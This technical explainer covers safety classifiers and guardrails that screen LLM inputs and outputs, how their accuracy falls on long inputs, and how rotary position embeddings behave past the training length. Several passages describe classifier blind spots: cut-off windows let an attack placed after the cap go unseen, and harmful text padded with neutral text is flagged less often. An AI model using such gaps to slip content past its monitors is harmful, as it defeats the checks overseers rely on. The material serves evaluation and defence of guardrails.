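# How safety classifiers trained on short inputs behave on long ones, and how far rotary position embeddings extrapolate

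## Safety classifiers and the lengths that limit them

A safety classifier, also called a guardrail or guard, is a model that reads a text and returns a verdict or score for harm or prompt injection. Developers use these classifiers to filter the inputs and outputs of a large language model. An input classifier reads the user's prompt before the main model does, so the system can refuse at that point. An output classifier reads the prompt together with the model's answer, so the system can withhold the answer. Some classifiers look for harmful content, such as help with violence or fraud. Others look for attacks on the main model, either jailbreaks (prompts written to override its safety training) or indirect prompt injections (instructions hidden in third-party content that the model reads while doing a task for its user).

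Most of these classifiers were trained on passages of a few hundred tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), while the systems they protect process documents of tens of thousands. A classifier can fail on such a document because the text extends to positions that never occurred in training. It can also fail because it learned a decision rule that holds only for short texts, or because the harmful passage makes up so little of the input that its signal is lost. The right repair depends on the cause, since rescaling the positions, for instance, does not correct a badly learned decision rule.

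### Tokens and attention

In English, 100 tokens come to about 75 words, so a limit of 512 tokens admits roughly 380 words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and revises the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention is the step in each layer that lets one token draw on others. From each token's vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value. To update token *i*, it multiplies the query of *i* with the key of every token *j* within its view and converts the results into weights with the softmax function:

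$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here *d* is the number of coordinates in a key. The layer then averages the values using these weights. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights always sum to one, and even an irrelevant token gets some weight, so adding a fourth token with a score of 0 lowers the first weight from 0.67 to 0.61.

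The formula does not represent the order of the tokens, so a model needs a separate way to mark position. The choice of method affects how the model behaves on long inputs.

### Encoders, generative guards and probes

The smallest classifiers are mostly encoders with a classification head. In an encoder such as BERT, every token can attend to every other, earlier or later. The encoder condenses the whole text into one vector, and the head, a small matrix of learned weights, turns that vector into one number per class. The classifier picks the class with the largest number. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) built a classifier of this kind, LeanGuard, from ModernBERT-large, an encoder with 395 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). This pretrained model is called the classifier's backbone. LeanGuard has three heads, which use the same vector to predict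 whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer complies with the request or refuses it.

A generative guard is a language model fine-tuned to write its verdict as text. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tests guards with 4 to 20 billion parameters. One of them, Qwen3Guard-Gen, writes "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", followed by a category of harm. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a strict mode, which counts controversial cases as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts them as safe. The verdict can also be expressed as a score. Before it writes, the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the logit for "unsafe" minus the logit for "safe" measures how strongly the model favors "unsafe". If the logit is 2.0 for "unsafe" and 0.5 for "safe", "unsafe" has 82% of their combined probability.

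Some generative guards write out their reasoning before the verdict. To test whether this helps, Na trained the same one-billion-parameter Llama model with and without reasoning. The average F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. A guard can also combine a generative model with classification heads. *SalamahBench* (2026) describes a streaming version of Qwen3Guard that puts two such heads on a Qwen3 backbone and gives a verdict after each token.

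A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal activations of the model it monitors. The model computes those activations anyway as it reads, so the probe adds little computation. The simplest probe multiplies an activation vector by learned weights and converts the sum into a probability. Na fitted a linear probe to the activations of a reasoning guard and found a harm score of about 0.67 both early in the chain of reasoning and at the verdict, which suggests that the verdict was fixed before the guard wrote its reasons. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) examines kNNGuard, a similar method that needs no training. The method stores the activations of 50 allowed and 50 rejected example texts and scores a new prompt by the labels of its 13 nearest neighbours among them.

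### Recall, misses and false alarms

Unsafe recall is the share of harmful inputs that a classifier flags. If a test contains 200 harmful prompts and the classifier flags 170, unsafe recall is 85% and the miss rate is 15%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the classifier flags. If it flags 20 out of 1,000, the rate is 2%. Unsafe recall and the false positive rate both depend on the threshold above which a score counts as harmful. With a lower threshold, the classifier flags more harmful inputs but also more harmless ones.

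Operators usually want a very low false positive rate, because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. If 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, a classifier with 85% recall and a 1% false positive rate raises 850 correct flags and 9,990 false alarms. For this reason developers often report recall at a fixed false positive rate. At 1%, Na measured recall of 44.8% for LeanGuard and 10.1% for the reasoning guard, although their F1 scores are similar. A threshold chosen on short texts carries over to long ones only if the scores do not shift as the input grows.

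### Llama Prompt Guard 2

Llama Prompt Guard 2 is a pair of openly available encoders that detect jailbreaks and prompt injections, labeling each text as benign or malicious. Their shared model card, Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, lists sizes of 22 and 86 million parameters, though the larger figure counts only the backbone. The first version, Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M*, also has "86M" in its name, but its weights file contains 278.8 million parameters. Most of the difference is the table of token vectors for a large multilingual vocabulary.

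Meta ran its own test on English jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%. The larger model flagged 97.5% of attacks and the smaller one 88.7%. The first version flagged 21.2%, even though its AUC (the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless text) was 0.987. The benchmark is private, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison.

Both models have a window of 512 tokens. In its developer documentation, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Meta advises developers to split longer text into segments and scan them in parallel, so that the scan finds violations "anywhere in the longer prompts". Both models are built on versions of Microsoft's DeBERTa, which marks position with learned vectors for relative distance. DeBERTa does not use rotary position embedding (RoPE), the method common in larger models, so the 512-token limit does not come from RoPE.

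### Four lengths that are easy to confuse

A model's maximum length, or context window, is the largest number of input tokens its developer specifies. The pretraining length is the longest input in the backbone's original training on general text, and the fine-tuning length is the longest input in the later training that turned the backbone into a classifier. The effective length is the input length up to which accuracy stays near its short-text level. A developer can find the first three in a configuration or a training script, but has to test the classifier to find its effective length, and decide how near accuracy must stay.

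Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, which is built on Qwen3-8B, shows how much these lengths can differ. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen3 models were trained on about 35 trillion tokens in sequences of 4,096, then in a final stage on hundreds of billions of tokens in sequences of 32,768. The pretraining length is therefore 32,768, but the final stage supplied at most a few per cent of the training tokens.

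The same backbone, Qwen3-8B, has three published maximum lengths. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), a study of tool use, lists a native length of 32,768 tokens, a setting of 40,960 in the released configuration, and an extended length of 131,072 with YaRN, a method that rescales rotary frequencies. For the guard itself, vLLM's deployment guide, *Qwen3Guard Gen 8B*, gives 32,768, and Qwen uses the same number in the launch command for the 4B version. These figures don't determine the fine-tuning length, which developers choose separately. In *Davinci-Tool*, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on sequences of up to 32,768 tokens and then ran it with a limit of 40,960.

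Chen and colleagues placed harmful texts inside neutral ones and measured the unsafe recall of Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B in strict mode. Recall was 87.9% at 256 words, 84.6% at 1,024, 80.0% at 4,096 and 62.8% at 16,384. The effective length is therefore between 1,024 and 4,096 words if recall must stay within five points of its value at 256 words, and between 4,096 and 16,384 words if it may fall by up to ten. The longest inputs were about 22,000 tokens, so recall fell by 25 points well within both the pretraining length and the maximum length. Adding neutral text also reduced the harmful share of the input, so the drop is not an effect of length alone.

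Small encoders tend to have a much lower length limit. *Semalith v1.4* (2026) presents a 184-million-parameter classifier fine-tuned at a length of 256 tokens and capped at the same length in use. The tokenizer discards the rest of a longer prompt, so an attack that starts at token 300 never reaches the model. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) fine-tunes a BERT guardrail with a limit of 512 tokens.

| Classifier | Form | Backbone | Maximum length (tokens) | Fine-tuning length (tokens) |
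|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M | encoder | DeBERTa-xsmall | 512 | not given on Meta's card |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M | encoder | mDeBERTa-base | 512 | not given on Meta's card |
| Semalith v1.4 | encoder | DeBERTa-v3-base | 256, rest cut off | 256 |
| BERT guardrail (*Beyond Red-Teaming*) | encoder | BERT | 512 | 512 |
| LeanGuard | encoder | ModernBERT-large | 512 as evaluated | 1,024 |
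| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 4B and 8B | generative | Qwen3 | 32,768 as served | – |
| kNNGuard | nearest neighbours on activations | Qwen3.5-4B or Gemma-4-E4B-it | – | none; reference texts of up to 256 |

A dash means the length has no confirmed figure. LeanGuard is unusual here because its fine-tuning length is twice the longest input that Na gives it in use.

### Why classifiers stay small and their training texts short

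A classifier that screens every request delays every answer. *Semalith v1.4* reports that, on one consumer graphics card processing a single prompt at a time, its encoder takes 11.6 milliseconds and Llama-Guard-3-8B, a generative guard, takes 387.4. The larger model also could not process a batch of 32 prompts within the card's 24 gigabytes of memory. On a data-centre chip, Meta's two encoders take 19.3 and 92.4 milliseconds for 512 tokens. Averages understate how long some users of a live service wait. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), which applies simple classifiers to a numerical summary of the prompt, reports a median of 41 milliseconds for its logistic regression, but 326 at the 99th percentile.

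Reasoning makes a guard slower still. Na estimates that LeanGuard uses about a hundred times less computation than a reasoning guard, assuming that the reasoning guard processes the full input again for each of the roughly hundred tokens it generates. Serving software that stores the keys and values of earlier tokens avoids most of that computation, so the difference is probably much smaller. The guard must still generate the tokens one after another, which is what matters to a user who is waiting.

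Long inputs also require more computation, because full attention compares every token with every other. This makes about 262,000 pairs for 512 tokens and 1.07 billion for 32,768, so a text 64 times as long has 4,096 times as many pairs. The increase applies in training as well as in use.

Even a developer willing to pay would have trouble finding long training examples. Chen and colleagues report that the average prompt in the public safety benchmarks they drew on ranges from 8.4 words in XSTest, which checks for exaggerated caution, to 182.1 words in S-Eval. Model answers are somewhat longer, averaging 272 words in WildGuardTest. At the usual ratio of tokens to words, 182 words is about 240 tokens, which fits even under Semalith's cap. These are mostly test sets, and training corpora could differ, but some of the sets come from collections that also supply training data. Aegis 2.0, whose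 test prompts average 45 words, has a training split too, as Ronchetti notes. Long documents are also expensive to label, because someone has to read the whole document before labeling it harmless.

When Na varied the input window of LeanGuard, 512 tokens were enough to match a one-billion-parameter reasoning guard. Na attributes this to public benchmarks, most of which are short or put the decisive content early. A classifier that cuts off everything after the first page loses almost nothing on those benchmarks, so they give developers no incentive to handle longer inputs.

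## How rotary position embedding encodes the distance between tokens

Because the attention formula does not depend on token order, an encoder with no way to mark position can fail to distinguish texts with different meanings. For example, "do not open the file; delete it" and "do not delete the file; open it" contain the same tokens. The query for "delete" is therefore the same in both texts, is compared with the same keys and produces the same attention weights. Every token ends up with the same vector in both texts, so a classification head that averages these vectors must give both the same classification. Reordering the inputs reorders the outputs and changes nothing else, a property called permutation equivariance.

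The property holds strictly for encoders. In a causal language model, a token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens, and *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) points out that the model can learn something about order from that restriction alone. Most developers add an explicit position signal to both kinds of model.

*Length Extrapolation of Transformers* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2023) divides these signals into absolute and relative encodings. An absolute encoding gives each position its own vector and adds it to the token's vector. BERT, for example, learns one vector for each of its 512 positions. A relative encoding works inside attention and represents the distance between two tokens, as DeBERTa does with learned vectors. RoPE, which Su and colleagues proposed in 2021, rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's absolute position, but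 position affects the resulting attention scores only through the distance between the two tokens.

### Rotating one pair of coordinates

RoPE changes the queries and keys just before the layer multiplies them, and leaves the values alone. The simplest case is a query with only two coordinates, which is an arrow in a plane. RoPE turns the arrow of the token at position *m* through the angle *m*θ, where θ is a fixed angle per token. In matrix form, it multiplies the query by

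$$R(m\theta)=\begin{pmatrix}\cos m\theta & -\sin m\theta\\ \sin m\theta & \cos m\theta\end{pmatrix}$$

The arrow keeps its length. Let the query have length |*q*| and point at angle α before the rotation, and let the key at position *n* have length |*k*| and point at angle β. Afterwards they point at α + *m*θ and β + *n*θ. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, so

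$$(R(m\theta)q)\cdot(R(n\theta)k)=|q|\,|k|\cos\big(\alpha-\beta+(m-n)\theta\big)$$

The expression depends on the positions only through the offset *m* − *n*, written *r* from here on. The difference α − β comes from the content of the two tokens.

Suppose θ is 0.01 radians per position, and a query at position 300 and a key at position 200 both have length 1 and point in the same direction before rotation. RoPE rotates the query by 3 radians and the key by 2, which leaves 1 radian between them and a score of cos 1, or about 0.54. At positions 1,300 and 1,200, the rotations are 13 and 12 radians, so the angle between them is still 1 radian and the score is the same.

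Expanding the cosine gives the same score in terms of the coordinates:

$$(q_1k_1+q_2k_2)\cos r\theta+(q_1k_2-q_2k_1)\sin r\theta$$

The first bracket is the ordinary dot product, which is the whole score when the offset is zero. The second bracket is zero when the two arrows start out parallel. If they do not start out parallel, the score can rise as the tokens move apart.

### From one pair to a whole attention head

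A real attention head has *d* coordinates, and RoPE divides them into *d*/2 pairs. Each pair turns at its own rate:

$$\theta_i=\text{base}^{-2i/d},\qquad i=0,1,\ldots,\tfrac{d}{2}-1$$

At position *m*, pair *i* rotates by the angle *m*θᵢ. Pair 0 always rotates by 1 radian per token, and each successive pair rotates more slowly.

The two-dimensional argument carries over because a dot product is a sum over coordinates. Write R with subscript *m* for the large matrix that has the small rotation matrices for position *m* along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Transposing a rotation matrix reverses the rotation, so

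$$(R_m q)^\top(R_n k)=q^\top R_m^\top R_n k=q^\top R_{n-m}k$$

Written out pair by pair, the score is

$$s(r)=\sum_{i=0}^{d/2-1}|q^{(i)}|\,|k^{(i)}|\cos(\phi_i+r\theta_i)$$

where φᵢ is the content angle α − β in pair *i*. The layer divides this sum by √*d* and applies the softmax as before. The identity concerns a given query and a given key. In deeper layers of a causal model, those vectors can themselves carry traces of absolute position.

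Implementations differ in which coordinates they pair. The formulas usually pair adjacent coordinates, but *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) notes that the four models it tests pair coordinate *j* with coordinate *j* + *d*/2. The mathematics is the same either way, but anyone inspecting a trained model needs to know which convention it uses, because in the second one the first stored coordinates do not make up the first pairs.

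The base is a design choice. The original value is 10,000, and *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs* (Huo and Li, 2026) gives the usual range as 10,000 to 1,000,000. The regular spacing of the rates is also a convention. *LeRoPE* (2026) describes models of 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters that learn the 32 rates during training. These models outperformed ordinary RoPE at every size, though at the largest size ordinary RoPE needed only 3.4% more computation to match them.

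### Wavelengths in a small head

The wavelength of a pair is the number of tokens over which it completes a full turn:

$$\lambda_i=\frac{2\pi}{\theta_i}$$

For example, a head with 64 coordinates, a base of 10,000 and a training length of 512 tokens has 32 pairs of coordinates. Each pair's wavelength is about a third longer than that of the pair before.

| Pair | Radians per token | Wavelength (tokens) | Turn over 512 tokens | Turn over 8,192 tokens |
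|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.3 | 81.5 turns | 1,304 turns |
| 8 | 0.1 | 62.8 | 8.1 turns | 130 turns |
| 15 | 0.0133 | 471 | 1.09 turns | 17.4 turns |
| 16 | 0.01 | 628 | 293° | 13.0 turns |
| 17 | 0.0075 | 838 | 220° | 9.8 turns |
| 18 | 0.0056 | 1,117 | 165° | 7.3 turns |
| 24 | 0.001 | 6,283 | 29.3° | 1.3 turns |
| 31 | 0.00013 | about 47,100 | 3.9° | 62.6° |

Pairs 0 to 15 complete at least one full turn within 512 tokens, so training covers their full circle of angles. Pairs 16 to 31 complete only part of a turn, and the slowest of them turns 3.9 degrees during training but would turn 62.6 degrees in an input of 8,192 tokens.

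*Extending Context Window of Large Language Models from a Distributional Perspective* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measures coverage more finely, by dividing the circle into 360 intervals and counting how many training positions fall into each. For pair 31 of the example head, the training positions fall into 4 of the 360 intervals.

Larger models with long training lengths also have uncovered pairs. For a head with 128 coordinates and a base of 500,000, as in Llama 3, *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* calculates that the fastest pair completes over 5,215 turns in 32,768 tokens and the slowest completes about a hundredth of a turn. By the wavelength formula, 42 of the 64 pairs complete a full turn in that window, leaving 22 that do not.

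### Signed offsets in encoders

The count of 16 covered pairs applies to causal models, where the key never comes after the query and offsets run from 0 to 511. In an encoder, a token also attends to later tokens, so offsets run from −511 to 511 and each pair turns both ways from its starting angle. Half a turn each way covers the circle. Pairs 16 and 17 both turn at least that far, with pair 17 turning 220 degrees each way. Pair 18 turns only 165 degrees each way, leaving an arc of about 30 degrees uncovered. An encoder with this head therefore has 18 covered pairs.

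Liu, Song and colleagues found the same two thresholds in *Beyond Real* (2025) while modifying attention in causal models. Over half a turn, the cosine in the score formula passes through all its values from 1 to −1, but the sine stays positive. Ordinary causal attention therefore covers every value of both only after a full turn. Their variant, RoPE++, adds a second set of attention scores that exposes the coordinates to both signs, so half a turn is enough.

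An angle counts as covered here if it occurs even once. Dimension pair 17 reaches half a turn at an offset of 419 tokens, and 3.3% of the token pairs in a 512-token input are at least that far apart. A text of 240 tokens, roughly the longest average among the safety benchmarks that Chen and colleagues surveyed, has no such pairs.

### What fast and slow pairs do

Small shifts in position change the angles of fast pairs much more than those of slow pairs. Moving a key by one token changes the angle in pair 0 by 57 degrees and the angle in pair 31 by less than a hundredth of a degree. But fast pairs also repeat sooner. After 44 tokens, pair 0 has completed seven turns and is about one degree from where it started, so in that pair an offset of 44 gives almost the same angle as an offset of zero.

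Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, call half of a pair's wavelength its field. Within the field, a larger distance always means a larger angle from the starting position, but beyond it two distances can look alike. The field is 3 tokens for pair 0, 314 for pair 16 and about 23,600 for pair 31.

Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, examined how Gemma 7B, a trained causal model with 128 pairs per head, uses them. They ran the model on ten quotations from Shakespeare and measured the average length of the queries and keys within each pair, because the product of the two lengths caps what the pair can add to a score. The slow pairs had by far the greatest average length in every layer. Fast pairs mattered mainly in the first and last layers.

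In the first layer, two of the 16 heads rely heavily on fast pairs. One attends to the current token and the other to the previous token, whatever the words are. Barbero and colleagues show how RoPE makes such a head possible. In their example, all keys are identical, and the query is the same vector rotated back by one step. After RoPE's rotations, the query aligns exactly with the previous token's key, while the fast pairs leave every other key misaligned. A head without position encoding cannot do this, because repeated tokens have identical keys.

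Barbero and colleagues suspect that the slow pairs carry meaning, since their contribution hardly changes with distance and so depends mostly on what the two tokens are. Some heads use both slow and fast pairs. One head in Gemma attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text. It appears to use fast pairs to detect the apostrophe's position and slow pairs to find the marker.

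To test the idea, they trained Gemma models with 2 billion parameters from scratch on sequences of about 8,000 tokens and left some pairs unrotated. They compared perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better), on two datasets.

| Variant | Perplexity on Wiki | Perplexity on FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs rotated | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| Slowest quarter unrotated | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Fastest quarter unrotated | 4.459 | 6.468 |
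| Only the fastest quarter rotated | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| No rotation | 4.859 | 6.643 |

Leaving the slowest quarter of the pairs unrotated gives a small gain on the first dataset and a negligible one on the second. This is good evidence that those pairs do not need their rotation at this length, but weaker evidence that they carry meaning, because the result would be the same if they did very little.

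Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie dispute the division into positional and semantic pairs. They argue that a slow pair still changes with distance, only more gradually, so it can represent position over long ranges. They measured how much each pair contributes to attention scores in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The contributions were nearly uniform before training and concentrated in the slow pairs afterward, with little difference between general instructions and mathematics problems. This agrees with the Gemma measurements but does not explain why models come to use slow pairs more.

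They argue that the distances over which tokens in the training data are related determine which pairs a model uses. They trained a two-layer attention network on artificial sequences of 4,096 tokens, divided into blocks whose tokens shared a hidden value plus random noise. The task was always to recover the token 16 positions back, and only the block length changed, from 32 to 2,048 tokens. With longer blocks, the network shifted to slower pairs. Its average rate was close to 3.02 divided by the block length, while their theory predicts π divided by the block length. Since the task and the type of content stayed the same, a split between position and meaning cannot account for the shift. However, the network is tiny, and natural language mixes many ranges of dependence.

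The two accounts are easier to reconcile once the input length is fixed. In the example head, suppose a query and key are parallel in pair 31. The pair's contribution falls by 0.2% when they are 512 tokens apart, so on short texts it compares almost only content. At 8,192 tokens apart it falls by 54%, so on long texts the pair also responds strongly to distance. Gemma and Qwen are causal models, so the findings from them apply to encoder classifiers only by analogy.

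Relying on fast pairs can also reverse which of two keys scores higher for a query, because the contribution of those pairs fluctuates with the offset. Wu and colleagues call this semantic reversal in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*. When slow pairs dominate instead, neighboring positions get nearly equal scores, which they call positional insensitivity. This conflict may explain the poorly used dimensions that *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) links to RoPE in heads that retrieve information over long distances.

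### Whether attention decays with distance

Su and colleagues argued that RoPE weakens attention between tokens as they move apart. If they are right, a classifier would give less weight to a harmful passage because it is far from the token that produces the verdict.

The claim holds when the query and key are parallel in every pair. The cosines then all equal 1 at an offset of 0 and diverge as the offset grows. For the example head, with equal lengths in all pairs, the average cosine is 0.97 at an offset of 1, 0.66 at 10, 0.56 at 100, 0.28 at 1,000 and 0.05 at 10,000. The decline is uneven but roughly logarithmic, because with each tenfold increase in distance, another eight pairs have turned by a radian or more. *Formalizing and Mitigating Structural Distortion in LLM Attention for Graph Reasoning* (2026) derives a similar logarithmic decline for the expected score, under stated assumptions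 about queries and keys.

*Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) proves that the sum of these cosines measures how much a head can favor a key similar to the query over a random key. This advantage shrinks with distance, and with a very small base it becomes negative at some distances. The paper also plots an upper bound on the attention score that falls with distance. Individual scores can still rise with distance beneath this upper bound, which does not imply a lower bound.

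Barbero and colleagues tested the decay claim with two kinds of vectors. Scores declined with distance when every coordinate of the query and key was 1, but not when they drew the coordinates independently from a normal distribution. Rotating such a random vector leaves its distribution unchanged, so distance makes no difference on average. They also proved that for any query and any chosen distance, there is a key whose score peaks at exactly that distance. In the formula for the whole head, this key makes each content angle φᵢ cancel the rotation *r*θᵢ.

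Whether attention in a trained model declines with distance has to be measured, because the model's queries and keys are neither identical nor random. *HoPE* (2024) reports that learned attention is high for nearby tokens, lower in between, and high again for the first tokens of the text. Models with RoPE also show this U-shaped pattern. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) finds that slowly rotating pairs produce some decay with distance, but much less than methods that subtract a penalty for distance. Across several layers of a causal model, the growing influence of early tokens counteracts this decay.

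Decay therefore tends to occur between tokens with matching content, and a head can learn to override it. Encoders lack the causal mask that favors early tokens, so the U-shape may not apply to them. In either kind of model, RoPE does not by itself prevent a classifier from attending to a distant harmful passage.

### What the formula permits on longer inputs

BERT stores its positions in a table with 512 rows, so it has no vector for a 513th token. RoPE uses the sine and cosine of the angle *m*θᵢ, which the model can compute for any position *m* without a learned value for that position. Zhao and colleagues note that relative encodings have no maximum position value. Software often calculates the sines and cosines in advance up to a configured length, but it can extend the list at any time with the same formula.

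A classifier with the example head, trained on texts of up to 512 tokens, can thus process 8,192 tokens and return a score if the software permits that length and there is enough memory. The accuracy of that score depends on what the model learned, and Huo and Li state that rotary models generalize reliably only to offsets that occurred in training.

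## What breaks when a rotary model reads past its training length

"Extrapolation" in a rotary model can mean that the model accepts inputs longer than those it was trained on, or that it performs as well on them as on short ones. RoPE guarantees only the first, because training never fitted the model's weights to the attention scores that arise when tokens are farther apart than in training.

### New angles in the slow pairs

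In the example head, with 64 coordinates and a training length of 512, the slow pairs cause the problem because training covers the full circle only for the fast ones. Pairs 21 to 31 turn less than a quarter circle in 512 tokens, so their cosines in the score formula are positive at every offset in training. In a text of 8,192 tokens, the cosines of pairs 21 to 29 become negative at some longer offsets. At those offsets, matching content in these pairs lowers the score, although it always raised the score in training.

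Liu and colleagues likewise attribute the poor extrapolation of causal models to negative sine and cosine values that the slowly rotating pairs first produce on longer inputs. An encoder attends in both directions, so its training already includes sines of both signs. But the cosine is the same in both directions, so its negative values are also new to an encoder on longer inputs.

Larger errors can arise when two pairs cancel each other within the training length and not beyond it. Suppose a query and key point the same way in pair 25 and opposite ways in pair 24, and the product of their lengths is 20 in both pairs. Together the two pairs contribute

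$$20\,\big(\cos r\theta_{25}-\cos r\theta_{24}\big)$$

The two pairs add nothing to the attention score at an offset of 0 and only 1.1 at 511, but they add 9.9 at 2,048 and 26.4 at 8,191. After division by √64 and exponentiation, they multiply the key's unnormalized weight by at most 1.15 within the training length, and by 27 at an offset of 8,191. Training doesn't prevent this because the loss never includes a score at that offset.

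Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) make this argument for a whole head in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*. They treat the score as a weighted sum of sines and cosines, which can fit almost any curve if there are enough pairs. Using the head size of LLaMA-7B (128 coordinates), they fitted such a sum to random points at offsets up to 2,048. The fitted curve stayed roughly between −1 and 1 in that range but went beyond 8,000 outside it. Almost every random set of points gave a curve with this problem.

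The exercise shows what the formula allows, but its coefficients did not come from a trained model. Chen, Wong and colleagues add that penalizing large coefficients can keep the curve about as small outside the range as inside it. How badly a real model fails therefore depends on its learned queries and keys.

### Why the model loses nearby evidence too

A model trained on 2,048 tokens can lose nearby information as well as distant information when it reads past that length. Chen, Wong and colleagues give the example of a question at position 3,000 whose answer is at position 2,900. The model cannot answer it, even though an offset of 100 is common in training.

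Softmax weights sum to one, so an abnormally high score for a key 2,500 tokens away reduces the weight on a key 100 tokens away. The layer then passes on a mixture of values unlike any in training, and the next layer computes its queries and keys from that mixture.

Position signals other than angles can also become unfamiliar. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) examines the parts of a model's internal vectors that vary with position, which form even in models without any position encoding. Beyond the context window, these parts take on new values and tend to collapse the attention distribution.

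In a causal model with a training length of 512, unlike in an encoder, the first 512 tokens never attend over an offset unseen in training, however much text follows. This does little to help a generative guard, because it computes its verdict at the end of the input, where the offsets are longest.

In an encoder that attends over the full text, even the first tokens are exposed to offsets unseen in training. In a text of 600 tokens, only the middle 424 are within 511 tokens of both ends, the largest offset seen in training, and in a text of 1,024 tokens, none are. Many encoders classify from a marker at the start, which attends across an unseen offset once the text reaches 513 tokens.

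### The first measurements

The standard early measurement of direct extrapolation comes from Chen, Wong and colleagues. They tested LLaMA-7B, which has a 2,048-token context window, on the PG-19 book collection. The model's perplexity was 7.20 at 2,048 tokens and above 1,000 at 4,096, which the researchers describe as comparable to an untrained model. It stayed above 1,000 at every longer length tested, up to 32,768.

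Doubling the input length was enough to ruin the model. This result showed that RoPE extrapolates poorly without modification, but the model dates from early 2023 and had a base of 10,000 and a short training length. Later models have larger bases and train on longer texts, and many fail more gradually.

### How the base limits usable length

Unseen angles do not explain every failure. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* uses a sum of cosines to measure how much an attention head favors similar keys over random ones. It defines the usable length as the greatest length within which this sum never becomes negative, and numerically finds the smallest base sufficient for a given length.

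| Length (tokens) | Smallest sufficient base |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,300 |
| 4,000 | 27,000 |
| 16,000 | 310,000 |
| 32,000 | 640,000 |
| 128,000 | 7.8 million |
| 1 million | 510 million |

This limit can apply even within the training length. The researchers trained a two-billion-parameter model from scratch on texts of 4,096 tokens, using a base of 100, and it could retrieve information only from about the last 500 tokens. Further training on texts of 32,000 tokens with a base of 10,000 increased the usable length, but it stayed far below 32,000. A base of one million increased it more.

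Another experiment in the paper separates the effect of the base from that of unseen angles. The researchers extended Llama-2-7B from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens with two sets of rotation rates, chosen so that neither produced unseen angles. They tested both models on Long-eval, which asks for the number on one of many similar lines. At 30,000 tokens, the model whose cosine sum was never negative answered 27% of the questions, while the model whose sum was negative at 2,554 offsets answered none.

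The bound is approximate. According to the table, a base of 10,000 should support fewer than 4,000 tokens, but Llama 2 uses that base with a training length of 4,096. The paper points out that a stack of layers can pass information on in several steps and so reach further than a single layer.

Raising the base does not help on every task. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026) tested models on strings longer than those in training and found that the usual base of 10,000 was not always the best. The best base appeared to depend on the pattern the model had to recognize.

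### Recent models past their training length

The newest figures come from *Jet-Long* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for extending rotary models and also tests the same models without it. Its main test is RULER, a set of 13 tasks in which a model has to find, track or combine information in a long text. The table gives the unmodified models' average accuracy in per cent.

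| Model | Native window (tokens) | At the native window | At twice that length | At four times that length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base model | 8,192 | 91.5 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, post-trained | 32,768 | 63.9 | 42.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 32,768 | 77.6 | 61.2 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | 262,144 | 74.7 | 67.2 | 26.8 |

Llama 3 has a rotary base of 500,000, well above the minimum of 310,000 that the cosine sum gives for 16,000 tokens, yet its accuracy falls to almost zero at that length. Meeting the minimum is therefore not enough when the model has never trained on the longer offsets.

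The Qwen3 models keep between two thirds and nine tenths of their accuracy at twice their native window, and lose most of it at four times. The number of slow pairs does not explain why they do better than Llama 3. The wavelength formula shows that 29 of the 64 pairs in a Llama 3 head complete less than a full turn in training, compared with 24 in the smaller Qwen3 models. A more likely reason is that Qwen3 normalizes its queries and keys before rotating them, which limits the coefficients in the score formula. Large coefficients cause the extreme values in the curve-fitting exercise. Tang and colleagues do not test this explanation.

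Liu and colleagues report a milder drop in much smaller models. They trained a rotary model with 776 million parameters on 4,096-token texts, then on 32,768-token texts with a larger base. Its RULER score was 33.0 at 16,000 tokens, 21.2 at 32,000 and 10.4 at 64,000. Much of the loss occurred before the model reached an unseen offset, so new angles alone cannot explain the score at 64,000.

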